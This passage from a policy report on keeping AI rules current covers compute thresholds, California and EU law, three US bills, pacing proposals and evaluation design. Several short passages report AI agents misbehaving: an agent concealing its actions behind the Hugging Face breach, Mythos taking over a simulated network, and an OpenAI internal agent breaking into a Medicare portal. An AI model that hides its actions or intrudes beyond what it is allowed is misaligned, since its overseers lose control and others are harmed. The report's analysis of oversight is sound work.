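| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | UK AISI | First edition in December 2025 | Limited to what UK AISI can test |
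| UN panel | 40 experts | A report in July 2026 and a brief 12 weeks later, with the next annual report due by May 2027 | Many subjects for a small panel |
| IPCC physical science reports | Scientists, with governments approving the summary | 5 to 8 years | Far too slow for AI |
| WHO guideline on Covid-19 drugs | An expert panel | About 10 weeks on average until March 2022 | Needs a permanent team |

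### Consensus and candour

Government delegates approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, while its scientists make sure the wording still matches the underlying report. In 2021 this took almost two weeks. A government will find it hard to dismiss a sentence it has approved, but delegates can also press for vaguer language.

Neither AI body gives governments this power. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and its findings do not need UN approval. Two members are American and two are Chinese, and they can take part without their governments having to agree on the text. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority if they lose scientific credibility or political legitimacy. Tony Oweke, who wrote it, formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

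Scientists can weaken a text even when governments are not involved. The July report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems. Salvaggio thinks the panel was trying to be neutral but made a political choice, because a definition that hides who is responsible could carry over into policy. The report partly addresses this criticism by identifying design and deployment decisions as the main causes of some harms.

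The September brief was more candid. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel gave two explanations for the Hugging Face breach. One was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and the more worrying one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring. Giving officials both explanations is more useful than giving them a compromise sentence that everyone can sign, because better cybersecurity will not fix a problem with training. Writers who still disagree after review should print the minority view and its reasons beside the main finding.

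Readers also need to know who funds the panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not show that a donor influenced a finding, and the brief criticised OpenAI. Still, a panel that calls itself independent should publish each donor's other interests in AI next to the amount given.

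### Breadth, depth and overlapping panels

The UN panel's July report covers seven areas, from farming and education to human rights and security, so it is useful to countries whose main concern is whether AI works in their languages. For example, one translation system translated "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak. The *International AI Safety Report* has less on such problems and more on how models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. General Assembly rules bar the UN panel from covering military AI, so its report leaves out biological and chemical misuse where this concerns the military.

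Bengio and colleagues narrowed their report, the *International AI Safety Report*, partly to complement the UN panel's work. But the panel's first brief was about losing control of AI agents, a topic that has its own chapter in the report. Some overlap is useful because two groups can catch each other's mistakes, but it is less useful when the groups are not really independent. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of it. The panel's July report and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) both cite Bengio and colleagues' February report. Officials should not treat agreement among these documents as several separate confirmations.

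The documents can also seem to disagree when they do not. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In July, the UN panel put the figure for conversational AI at over a billion. The later date probably explains much of the difference, and different definitions may explain the rest. The two groups could avoid such confusion by sharing a public table of basic figures, each with its source, definition and date. They could then interpret the figures separately and publish a short annual list of the points on which they really disagree.

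### A schedule for fast and slow chapters

The *International AI Safety Report* could combine its yearly edition with regular updates to the chapters that change fastest. If the next full edition appears in February 2027, updates could follow in June and October. This four-month cycle would be short enough for scores if the delay between cut-off and publication were one month, because the evidence-age formula would then allow up to 5.2 months between updates. If the delay stayed at two months, the limit would fall to 3.2 months and the cycle would be too long.

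| Part of the report | Regular renewal | What would prompt an earlier notice |
|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities | Every 4 months | A model passes a test that all earlier models failed |
| Cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks | Every 4 months | Strong evidence that a model gets attackers past an important obstacle |
| Loss of control | Every 4 months | An agent causes a serious incident outside a test |
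| Safeguards and open-weight models | Every 4 months | A widely used safeguard fails, or an open-weight model catches up in a dangerous skill |
| Jobs and human autonomy | Yearly | A large study contradicts the main conclusion |
| Risk management and society's resilience | Yearly | A major law takes effect or collapses |

Two editors could search for new evidence every month and check, as living reviews do, whether each result would change a main conclusion or the writers' confidence in it. If so, they would publish a two-page notice within two weeks. In 2026 they would probably have issued one in April, when Mythos took over a simulated company network, and another after the Hugging Face breach.

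Each regular update would need a strict four-week timetable. The writers would draft in the first week, and two outside specialists would review each chapter in the second. In the third week, the advisory panel would look for errors, and companies would check the facts about their own models. The writers would make corrections and publish in the fourth. Anyone who missed the deadline could comment on the next update instead of delaying this one. The writers would print any unresolved objections.

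This review would be lighter than the full report's, so more mistakes would get through. Numbered versions and a list of corrections would help readers catch them, and the yearly edition would let the slower reviewers examine everything again. The workload is modest. If five chapters each needed two writers for four weeks for each update, two updates a year would take 80 person-weeks of writing, or less than two full-time jobs, plus the monthly searches and the reviewers' time.

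Frequent updates could also overwhelm the officials they are meant to help. Each update should open with a page listing only the conclusions that have changed, using the same measures as before. When METR or another tester replaces its tasks, the writers should give both the old and new measures for one edition. If a chapter's conclusions have not changed, the writers only need to say so and give the date of the latest check.

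## Writing rules that change with the evidence

An official who has read the latest summary may still have to apply a rule written for older models. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations than that.

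SB 53 may still cover Anthropic in part. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that "most" does not rule out the strongest models, such as Mythos, having used more than 10^26 operations. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 once it trains a single model above that threshold, but the duties to publish a report at release and to tell the state about incidents apply only to models above it. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so this gap matters more for a developer that does only what the law requires.

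### Why training compute is a weak test

Legislators had sensible reasons for choosing training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. A company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and an inspector can check the figure against records of the chips it ran. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, which cannot afford training on that scale.

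Better algorithms weaken the test because developers need less computing power to reach the same ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

C / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations needs about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. Cutting the threshold to a sixth of its level every year would keep up with the most efficient developers, but it would also cover less efficient developers whose models are much weaker. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than extra computing power has, though computing power remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

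The test also doesn't count the computing power a model uses to answer a question. Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving at hacking at 100 million tokens. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would use about 2 × 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens. That much computing can determine whether an attack succeeds, but it is only one five-millionth of SB 53's threshold.

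Rules could instead identify a company by its spending. California's SB 27, a bill introduced on 8 December 2026, applies to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, support it in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026). A company is less likely to escape a spending threshold than a compute threshold, because if it finds a cheaper way to train a model, it will usually spend the savings on more research. But this test would miss a small company that adapts a powerful open-weight model.

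### Five ways to build in change

Any threshold legislators choose will become outdated, but they can decide how the rule will change. The following table compares the delays built into five approaches. The last column shows how much the leading models' time horizons would grow during each delay if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Approach | Example | Delay | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rule | A developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches 10^25 operations | 2 weeks | 1.1 |
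| Power to amend definitions | The Commission changes the EU threshold, and the European Parliament and member states can object | 3 to 6 months, after drafting | 1.8 to 3.2 |
| Code of practice | The EU code for general-purpose AI | About 9 months to write the first version | 6 |
| Technical standards | European standards for high-risk AI systems, requested in May 2023 | Unfinished after 30 months | More than 300 |
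| Expiry date | A draft US bill to override state AI laws for three years | 3 years | About 1,000 |

**Trigger rules** are the fastest because legislators decide in advance what will happen. The rule has to take effect early enough for people to prepare. Suppose officials want a safeguard in place before models reach a time horizon of H, the safeguard takes S months to build, and a measurement takes L months to reach them. With a doubling time of D months, the trigger should be no higher than:

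H / 2^((S + L)/D)

If H is 100 hours, S is six months and L is one month, the trigger should be about 26 hours. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks, so work on that safeguard should already have begun. The 100-hour figure is only an example, since nobody has shown that danger begins at a particular time horizon.

Rules that change with the evidence need reliable measurements to trigger them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers often convert the loss into perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10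 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely next tokens.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it falls when better algorithms make pretraining more effective. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response and called loss an excellent research tool, but warned that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that other rules must cover. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well, so a company could stay within the limit and still make the model much more capable. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text and in the same way, or their figures would not be comparable.

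The EU code gives companies more choice. They run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or the computing power a model uses to answer. This avoids relying on one number, but it also lets companies choose convenient triggers. A regulator should at least see the triggers before training starts.

**Powers to amend definitions** vary widely in strength. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consult academics, companies and the open-source community. It must also consider how simple a definition is, whether developers can tell beforehand that it covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria favour measures such as compute and spending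 over tests of ability, which developers can run only once they have a model.

The department can recommend changes but cannot make them. A bill that the legislature passes in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, a year after the first recommendation, and horizons would have grown tenfold by then. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can change the training-compute threshold for systemic-risk models without a new law. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example because of its abilities or number of users, though the developer can contest the decision. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such a model, which gives researchers a direct way to affect which models the rules cover.

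An agency that can tighten a rule quickly may also be able to weaken it quickly. The White House's control over what CAISI publishes shows that a technical agency can lose its independence within months. A law could let the agency tighten a definition within 30 days but require a public explanation and a longer wait before it relaxes one. Companies would reasonably object that a mistaken rule could last too long. Each emergency change should therefore lapse after, say, six months unless the agency publishes evidence for keeping it.

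Codes of practice let the people who understand the technology write the details. For the EU code, 13 independent experts led four working groups, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere commented on successive drafts. The process began in September 2024, and the code appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. The group leaders held separate workshops with the developers. These workshops helped the leaders write workable rules but gave companies more influence than most participants had.

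The resulting safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year and, with some exceptions, to update the reports on their strongest models at least every six months. Six months is slightly too long to wait for new test scores, but developers also have to update a report when something important changes.

The code is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that does not sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later, so non-signatories now have more reason to comply. The Act tells the EU's AI Office to encourage reviews of the code but sets no date for them. A fixed yearly review would be better, with earlier changes to any part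 that a serious incident shows to be inadequate.

Technical standards are more detailed than codes and can give companies legal certainty. European standards bodies were supposed to finish theirs for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for many of these systems by up to 16 months. Because standards can be this slow, they should cover matters that rarely change, such as how to record a test or calculate its uncertainty, rather than test scores or lists of dangerous abilities. A law should also name a temporary method for companies to use if a standard is late, so that the delay does not postpone their legal duty.

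**Expiry dates** force legislators to reconsider a rule. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft from two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would have overridden state rules for three years. An expiry date is useful because a ban on state laws could otherwise outlast the reasons for it. But at the current pace, time horizons would double about ten times in those three years, and even at METR's slowest January estimate, they would grow about 50-fold.

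An expiry date can also end a useful rule by accident. A 2015 US law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats with each other and the government. It lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it, and the protection did not return until mid-November. It is safer to require a review of a safety duty by a fixed date and leave the duty in force until legislators replace it.

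### How much evidence a rule needs

Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments need before writing a rule, even one that is easy to change. In the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence and credible analysis, because policies based on speculation may target the wrong danger and be hard to undo. They still call on governments to act while the evidence is incomplete, by encouraging testing before release, requiring companies to be more open about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers who look for flaws.

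*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) was a reply to earlier calls for this approach, some from the same researchers. Casper and colleagues warn that a high standard of proof can become an excuse for delay, and compare it to tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanding more research while evidence of harm accumulated. The available evidence is also biased, because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are easier to measure, and there is no record of a kind of accident that has never happened. The researchers therefore want the first AI rules to help people find and study risks, and they list 15 measures for doing so, including registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

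The two sides agree on much of what governments should do first. They disagree mainly about who should have to prove their case while the evidence is incomplete. A simple calculation shows why the answer can differ between rules. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, H the harm a rule would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having when:

p × H > C, or p > C/H

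Suppose H is 100, in arbitrary units. A reporting duty with a burden of 1 is worth having if p, the chance of danger, is above 1%, while a long ban on new models with a burden of 40 needs p to be above 40%. Demanding the same proof for both would block light rules that are easy to justify. The calculation depends on guesses about H, and it won't settle a disagreement about the chance of a catastrophe. But it shows why a reporting rule needs less evidence than a ban, and the reports can then improve everyone's estimate of p.

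SB 53 follows this middle course. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that the law aims to ease the evidence dilemma by producing more evidence for later policies. Companies are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report leaves some difficult choices to California, such as how detailed companies' plans should be and how officials should sort incident reports.

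It is too early to know whether the approach works. The first public summaries of incidents are not due until 2027, and the compute threshold may exclude important models. One of the report's contributors now works at the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves spread expertise, but they are a reason to seek advice on the law's next version from people with no ties to the companies.

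A larger danger is that collecting evidence replaces acting on it. A reporting law should specify who must read the reports and what they must do if, for example, three companies report the same kind of loss of control within a year. The official in charge could still decide against a new rule, but would have to explain why publicly by a fixed date.

### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, a sharp change from the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June.

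| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revised bill | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who produces the evidence | Companies and independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Companies, and government evaluators working inside them |
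| What the government does with it | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Decides whether to approve each advanced model for release | Sets safety standards and can block models that fail them |

The original FRONTIER Act from July would have produced the widest range of documents. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards (short public descriptions of a model), risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with duties that vary with the developer's size. Trahan's revised version no longer has Obernolte's formal support, although the two are still talking. Without binding standards, its effect would depend heavily on whether the regulator was willing to block a model.

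The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Companies would have a strong reason to provide good evidence because they couldn't release anything without approval. Hashim and colleagues consider this a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A law could improve on the current system by giving companies published criteria and a way to appeal. But licensing also concentrates attention on the release date, and the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal system.

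Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before release and before the company's own staff could use them. They would see evidence that an outside auditor might not know to ask for. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give companies a financial reason to look for problems the evaluators miss. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, adds that the bill includes incident reporting and civil penalties, and quotes Jacobs as saying it is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Maloy is the bill's only Republican backer.

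All three bills would send information to the new regulator, but a university group would benefit only if the regulator published some of it. Because CAISI has been silent since June, legislators should write publication deadlines into the bill instead of leaving them to the regulator.

Timing is the SAFE AI Act's biggest weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, when horizons may have grown 32-fold. Some delay is unavoidable because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards, but it could start collecting incident reports and existing test results sooner. A staged timetable could require those within 60 days, place evaluators in the largest companies within six months and leave only the full standards until later. The other two bills would also take time,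 because a regulator must be set up before it can approve auditors.

The executive branch can move much faster than Congress. A White House group called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Such a deadline gets auditors working while Congress debates, but this administration or the next could drop the requirement just as quickly.

### Slowing development

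Governments can also narrow the gap between rules and technology by slowing the technology. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing the frontier" as controlling when developers in a given place create AI above a specified level of ability. If horizons doubled every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6, they would grow less than sixfold during the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay, instead of 32-fold. That would help officials as much as cutting the delay to nine months at the current pace.

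In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a law narrower than a pause (Amodei, 2026). It would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and government control over the pace of the frontier. One speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian countries might build advanced AI first, the technology has large benefits, and Amodei believes it can be built safely.

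Sixty days would give evaluators enough time to test a model, wait for fixes and test it again. The effect on the pace is harder to estimate. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every four months. If all its research stopped during a 60-day wait, each new model would take six months. The doubling time for horizons would rise from 3.6 to 5.4 months, so they would grow about tenfold in 18 months. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff and older models would keep working during the wait.

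In November, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while continuing smaller-scale research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the two articles by Lifland and colleagues, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate depends on modelling assumptions, but a company could plausibly make up much of the lost time, and its rivals plausibly would not wait. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's security, but it is not a substitute for a rule that applies to everyone.

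Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Two weeks leaves almost no time to fix the problems evaluators find.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies seek rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. It deserves attention because audits and embedded evaluators are expensive and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the details. In October, Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) had criticised the company for proposing rules that were too weak. A leaked bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Hashim thought it could have made it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

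Both criticisms are reasons to judge each rule by which companies it would restrict. A requirement that every developer hire three auditors would favour large companies. A speed limit that applies only above $1 billion in yearly research spending would restrict Anthropic and its main rivals but not start-ups. Such a limit could still protect the leaders' position if they all had to slow down together, so it should apply to new entrants only once they reach the same size.

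In September, Sacks had given Amodei a different answer, telling the leading companies to go ahead and slow down without asking anyone's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe. The forecast for Anthropic's delay is a good argument against both positions, because a company that slows down alone bears the whole burden and barely delays the arrival of dangerous models.

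The strongest objection to an American slowdown is that Chinese developers would catch up. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese developers would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced research to steal. This is probably partly right, but the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are only months behind, and a developer that close depends less on copying the leader. A short wait between models would therefore carry much less risk than a long pause without China's agreement.

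Any speed limit also has to be enforceable. From 1 April 2027, SB 27 would restrict the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research, and would impose a wait like Amodei's. A company could try to evade the cap by labelling research as customer service or safety work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how many hours each chip spends on each task and publish the totals. In their example, research on new capabilities takes 66% of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20% with one. They concede that the basic method could not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

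Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already offers figures on computing use and measures of how much research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. If other companies adopted the same definitions now, regulators would have a baseline from before any cap took effect. Without one, a company could inflate its research budget in the last few months before the cap and then claim to have cut it.

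## Getting policymakers' questions into research

Legislators who want to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research need researchers to develop reliable ways to enforce the cap, ideally before the law takes effect. But legislators have few ways to ask researchers for anything, and some people in AI safety think this is the main obstacle to good AI law.

### The argument for direct links

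The argument is that technical methods are not keeping AI under control, so governments have to regulate it. Legislators don't know which rules are technically feasible, and researchers don't know what measurements and tools a future rule would need, so nobody develops them. Think tanks and campaign groups explain research to officials but seldom bring officials' questions back. The EU's AI Office directs some technical research, but it does so to carry out the AI Act, not to prepare further laws. On this view, people already know enough about the risks and the kinds of law they want, but they lack a direct connection between legislators and researchers that would get the tools built.

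There is some support for this. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to back work on tools for slowing automated AI development, which suggests that good tools did not yet exist. The argument is strongest for legislators, because a member of Congress has no research budget and can no longer turn to the Office of Technology Assessment. Government agencies have closer ties to researchers. UK AISI, for example, pays outside researchers and assigns its own staff to help them plan their projects.

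Closer contact between legislators and researchers would, however, do little about weak incentives or the slow uptake of existing methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. On child sexual abuse images, it describes the science as comparatively mature and blames slow standardisation and adoption. Closer contact would help most where knowledge is missing, such as how well a model can attack an actively defended network, provided officials ask questions that researchers can answer.

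### Turning "Is it safe?" into a research question

At a panel in New Delhi in February 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI policy to aviation. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), her point was that regulators set the distance between aircraft using a runway only after extensive research, testing and simulation. Unlike the question of how far apart two aircraft must be, "Is this model safe to release?" has no numerical answer, so officials and researchers have to divide it into parts. The answers in the following table are illustrative.

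| Part | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Criminals with little technical skill use the model to take over a hospital's network | Officials, with advice from hospitals and security agencies |
| Measurable capability | How often the model takes control of a simulated hospital network with active defenders, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Researchers |
| Threshold | 20% of attempts | Officials, once researchers have explained what that rate would mean for hospitals |
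| Acceptable error rate | At most a 5% chance of clearing a model that reaches the threshold | Officials |
| Deadline | Day 14 of a 30-day test period | Officials, once researchers have said what is possible |

The capability needs the most detail, because a model's score can depend heavily on its tools, token budget and other set-up. The score also measures what the model can do alone. To find out how much the model helps unskilled criminals, researchers would need an uplift study, which compares people with and without access to the model. Recruiting participants takes time, so an uplift study is unlikely to fit into 14 days.

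The error rate determines how many attempts the researchers need. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that it fails all n attempts is:

(1 − p)^n

A model at the 20% threshold has an 11% chance of failing all of 10 attempts, the number UK AISI made on its simulated corporate network. With 14 attempts, the chance falls to 4.4%, so requiring 14 failures in a row would meet the officials' 5% limit. But this test would also hold back many weaker models. A model that succeeds only 5% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. With more attempts, the test could allow some successes and still meet the 5% limit, which would reduce these false alarms.

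| Attempts | Clear the model if it succeeds | Chance of clearing a model with a 20% success rate | Chance of holding back a model with a 5% success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Never | 4.4% | 51% |
| 22 | At most once | 4.8% | 30% |
| 44 | At most four times | 4.4% | 7% |

Researchers can calculate this table, but they cannot say whether avoiding false alarms is worth three times as many attempts, because that depends on how much a delay would harm the developer and its customers. The attempts can run at the same time, so the extra expense is mostly computing, with 44 attempts using up to 4.4 billion tokens. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent and that the simulated network resembles a real one. If it doesn't, extra attempts won't correct the problem.

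The 14-day deadline causes the most trouble, because nobody can build a realistic defended hospital network in that time. Officials therefore have to ask for one months before they know which model they will test. Even a good result answers only part of the original question, because it covers one threat and officials still have to weigh the remaining risk against the model's benefits.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists agreed risk thresholds among the needs common to all seven of its policy areas. But it excludes research on AI policy, so it leaves open who should set the thresholds and how many errors to accept.

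### Two attempts to bring researchers and officials together

*Troubling translation* (Meyer, Oduro, Marwick and Johnson, 2025) uses two case studies to dispute the claim, which researchers often hear, that officials would use their work if they "translated" it into simpler language. One is the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which NIST set up to develop guidelines and standards with outside organisations. The other is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, which Charley Johnson of Data & Society describes as a peer-learning group of scholars, researchers and government leaders.

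Meyer and colleagues focus mainly on sociotechnical research, which examines the social, cultural and economic conditions in which people build and use a technology. They conclude that, besides writing more simply, researchers have to build relationships with officials and learn to work in settings where academics, policymakers and practitioners are not on an equal footing. They also recommend existing government schemes for bringing researchers into policymaking, which many academics may not know about.

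Johnson had led the collaborative and Oduro had attended the workshop that launched the consortium, so the researchers had access to details that outsiders would miss, but they also had a stake in the conclusion. Two cases cannot show how much relationships matter compared with money or a change of government.

The consortium's early history fits their criticism of translation. At the launch workshop in November 2023, Oduro asked that every working group consider civil society's concerns, such as bias and discrimination. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls that this did not happen, and that a proposed group on society and technology became one on safety and security. Ten months after the workshop, researchers and civil society leaders were still recommending that tests of AI models include sociotechnical perspectives, according to the Institute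 for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024).

The organisers had different priorities, and nothing suggests that they misunderstood the request. Clearer writing would therefore not have helped, and a good relationship might not have either. Researchers need some say over the agenda, as the farmers' county committees have in agricultural extension.

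The consortium originally brought together more than 280 organisations. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption. One of its six task groups will gather open questions about evaluation from different kinds of organisation and rank them. Another will write early drafts of standards for private standards bodies to develop. Both could bring practical questions to researchers. However, the main group on bias and other limitations of language models works with an intelligence research agency to make the models useful for intelligence analysis, which is not what Oduro had asked for.

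NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, bar individuals from joining and require each organisation's agreement to name everyone who takes part, even informally or briefly. A new team member has to wait for a signed amendment before taking part. Members must use approved wording when they describe the consortium in public, and NIST asks to clear opinion articles in advance. These rules protect NIST from members who advertise its endorsement, but they make it hard for an official to ring a professor with a quick question. They may also put off researchers who want to criticise the consortium's work.

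### Research agendas

Publishing a research agenda is the easiest way to tell researchers what officials need. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a good example because governments, companies and academics all worked on it. Song and colleagues explain that a committee of eight experts drafted the first edition from the *International AI Safety Report* and other agendas. Participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and at a meeting on 26 April 2025, and the draft went through several revisions before publication on 8 May.

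The second edition followed the same method with participants from 13 countries. Its 14-member steering committee included a Singaporean official and the head of the Frontier Model Forum. The group met on 18 and 19 May 2026 and published in July. A new guide sorts the research by policy area, so an official worried about biological weapons can quickly find work on uplift, training data filters and DNA order screening. Consensus makes the list credible, though it probably favours topics nobody objects to. The document also provides no funding, so researchers can ignore it.

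### Public and industry grants

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run three grant programmes. The Systemic AI Safety Grants gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public services, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*. The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI misuse and security. The Alignment Project is the largest, with grants of up to £1 million.

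The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The total budget grew from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 per funded project, and includes £5.6 million from OpenAI. Each shortlisted applicant spent four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of the sponsors then assessed it. This is the kind of direct link that is missing, according to the argument about AI law, although it connects researchers with an agency rather than with legislators.

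Companies that contribute to the Alignment Project may have some influence over which projects it funds. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. UK AISI could publish those criteria and the scores so that outsiders can check whether a company's preferences changed the result.

The AI Safety Fund depends more heavily on industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors created it in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that share more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Some fit the hospital example closely, such as a study of how people perform in cybersecurity with and without AI tools. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran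 the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the companies' own forum took over, which kept the fund going but made it less independent of the companies.

### Rapid calls and ordinary grants

Ordinary research grants are slow. The US National Science Foundation, for example, aims to decide on most proposals within six months. The Alignment Project planned to decide within ten weeks, between its application deadline on 10 September 2025 and 19 November. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards on 20 February 2026, 163 days after the deadline, though applicants may have heard earlier. Leading models' time horizons grow about 2.8-fold in 163 days.

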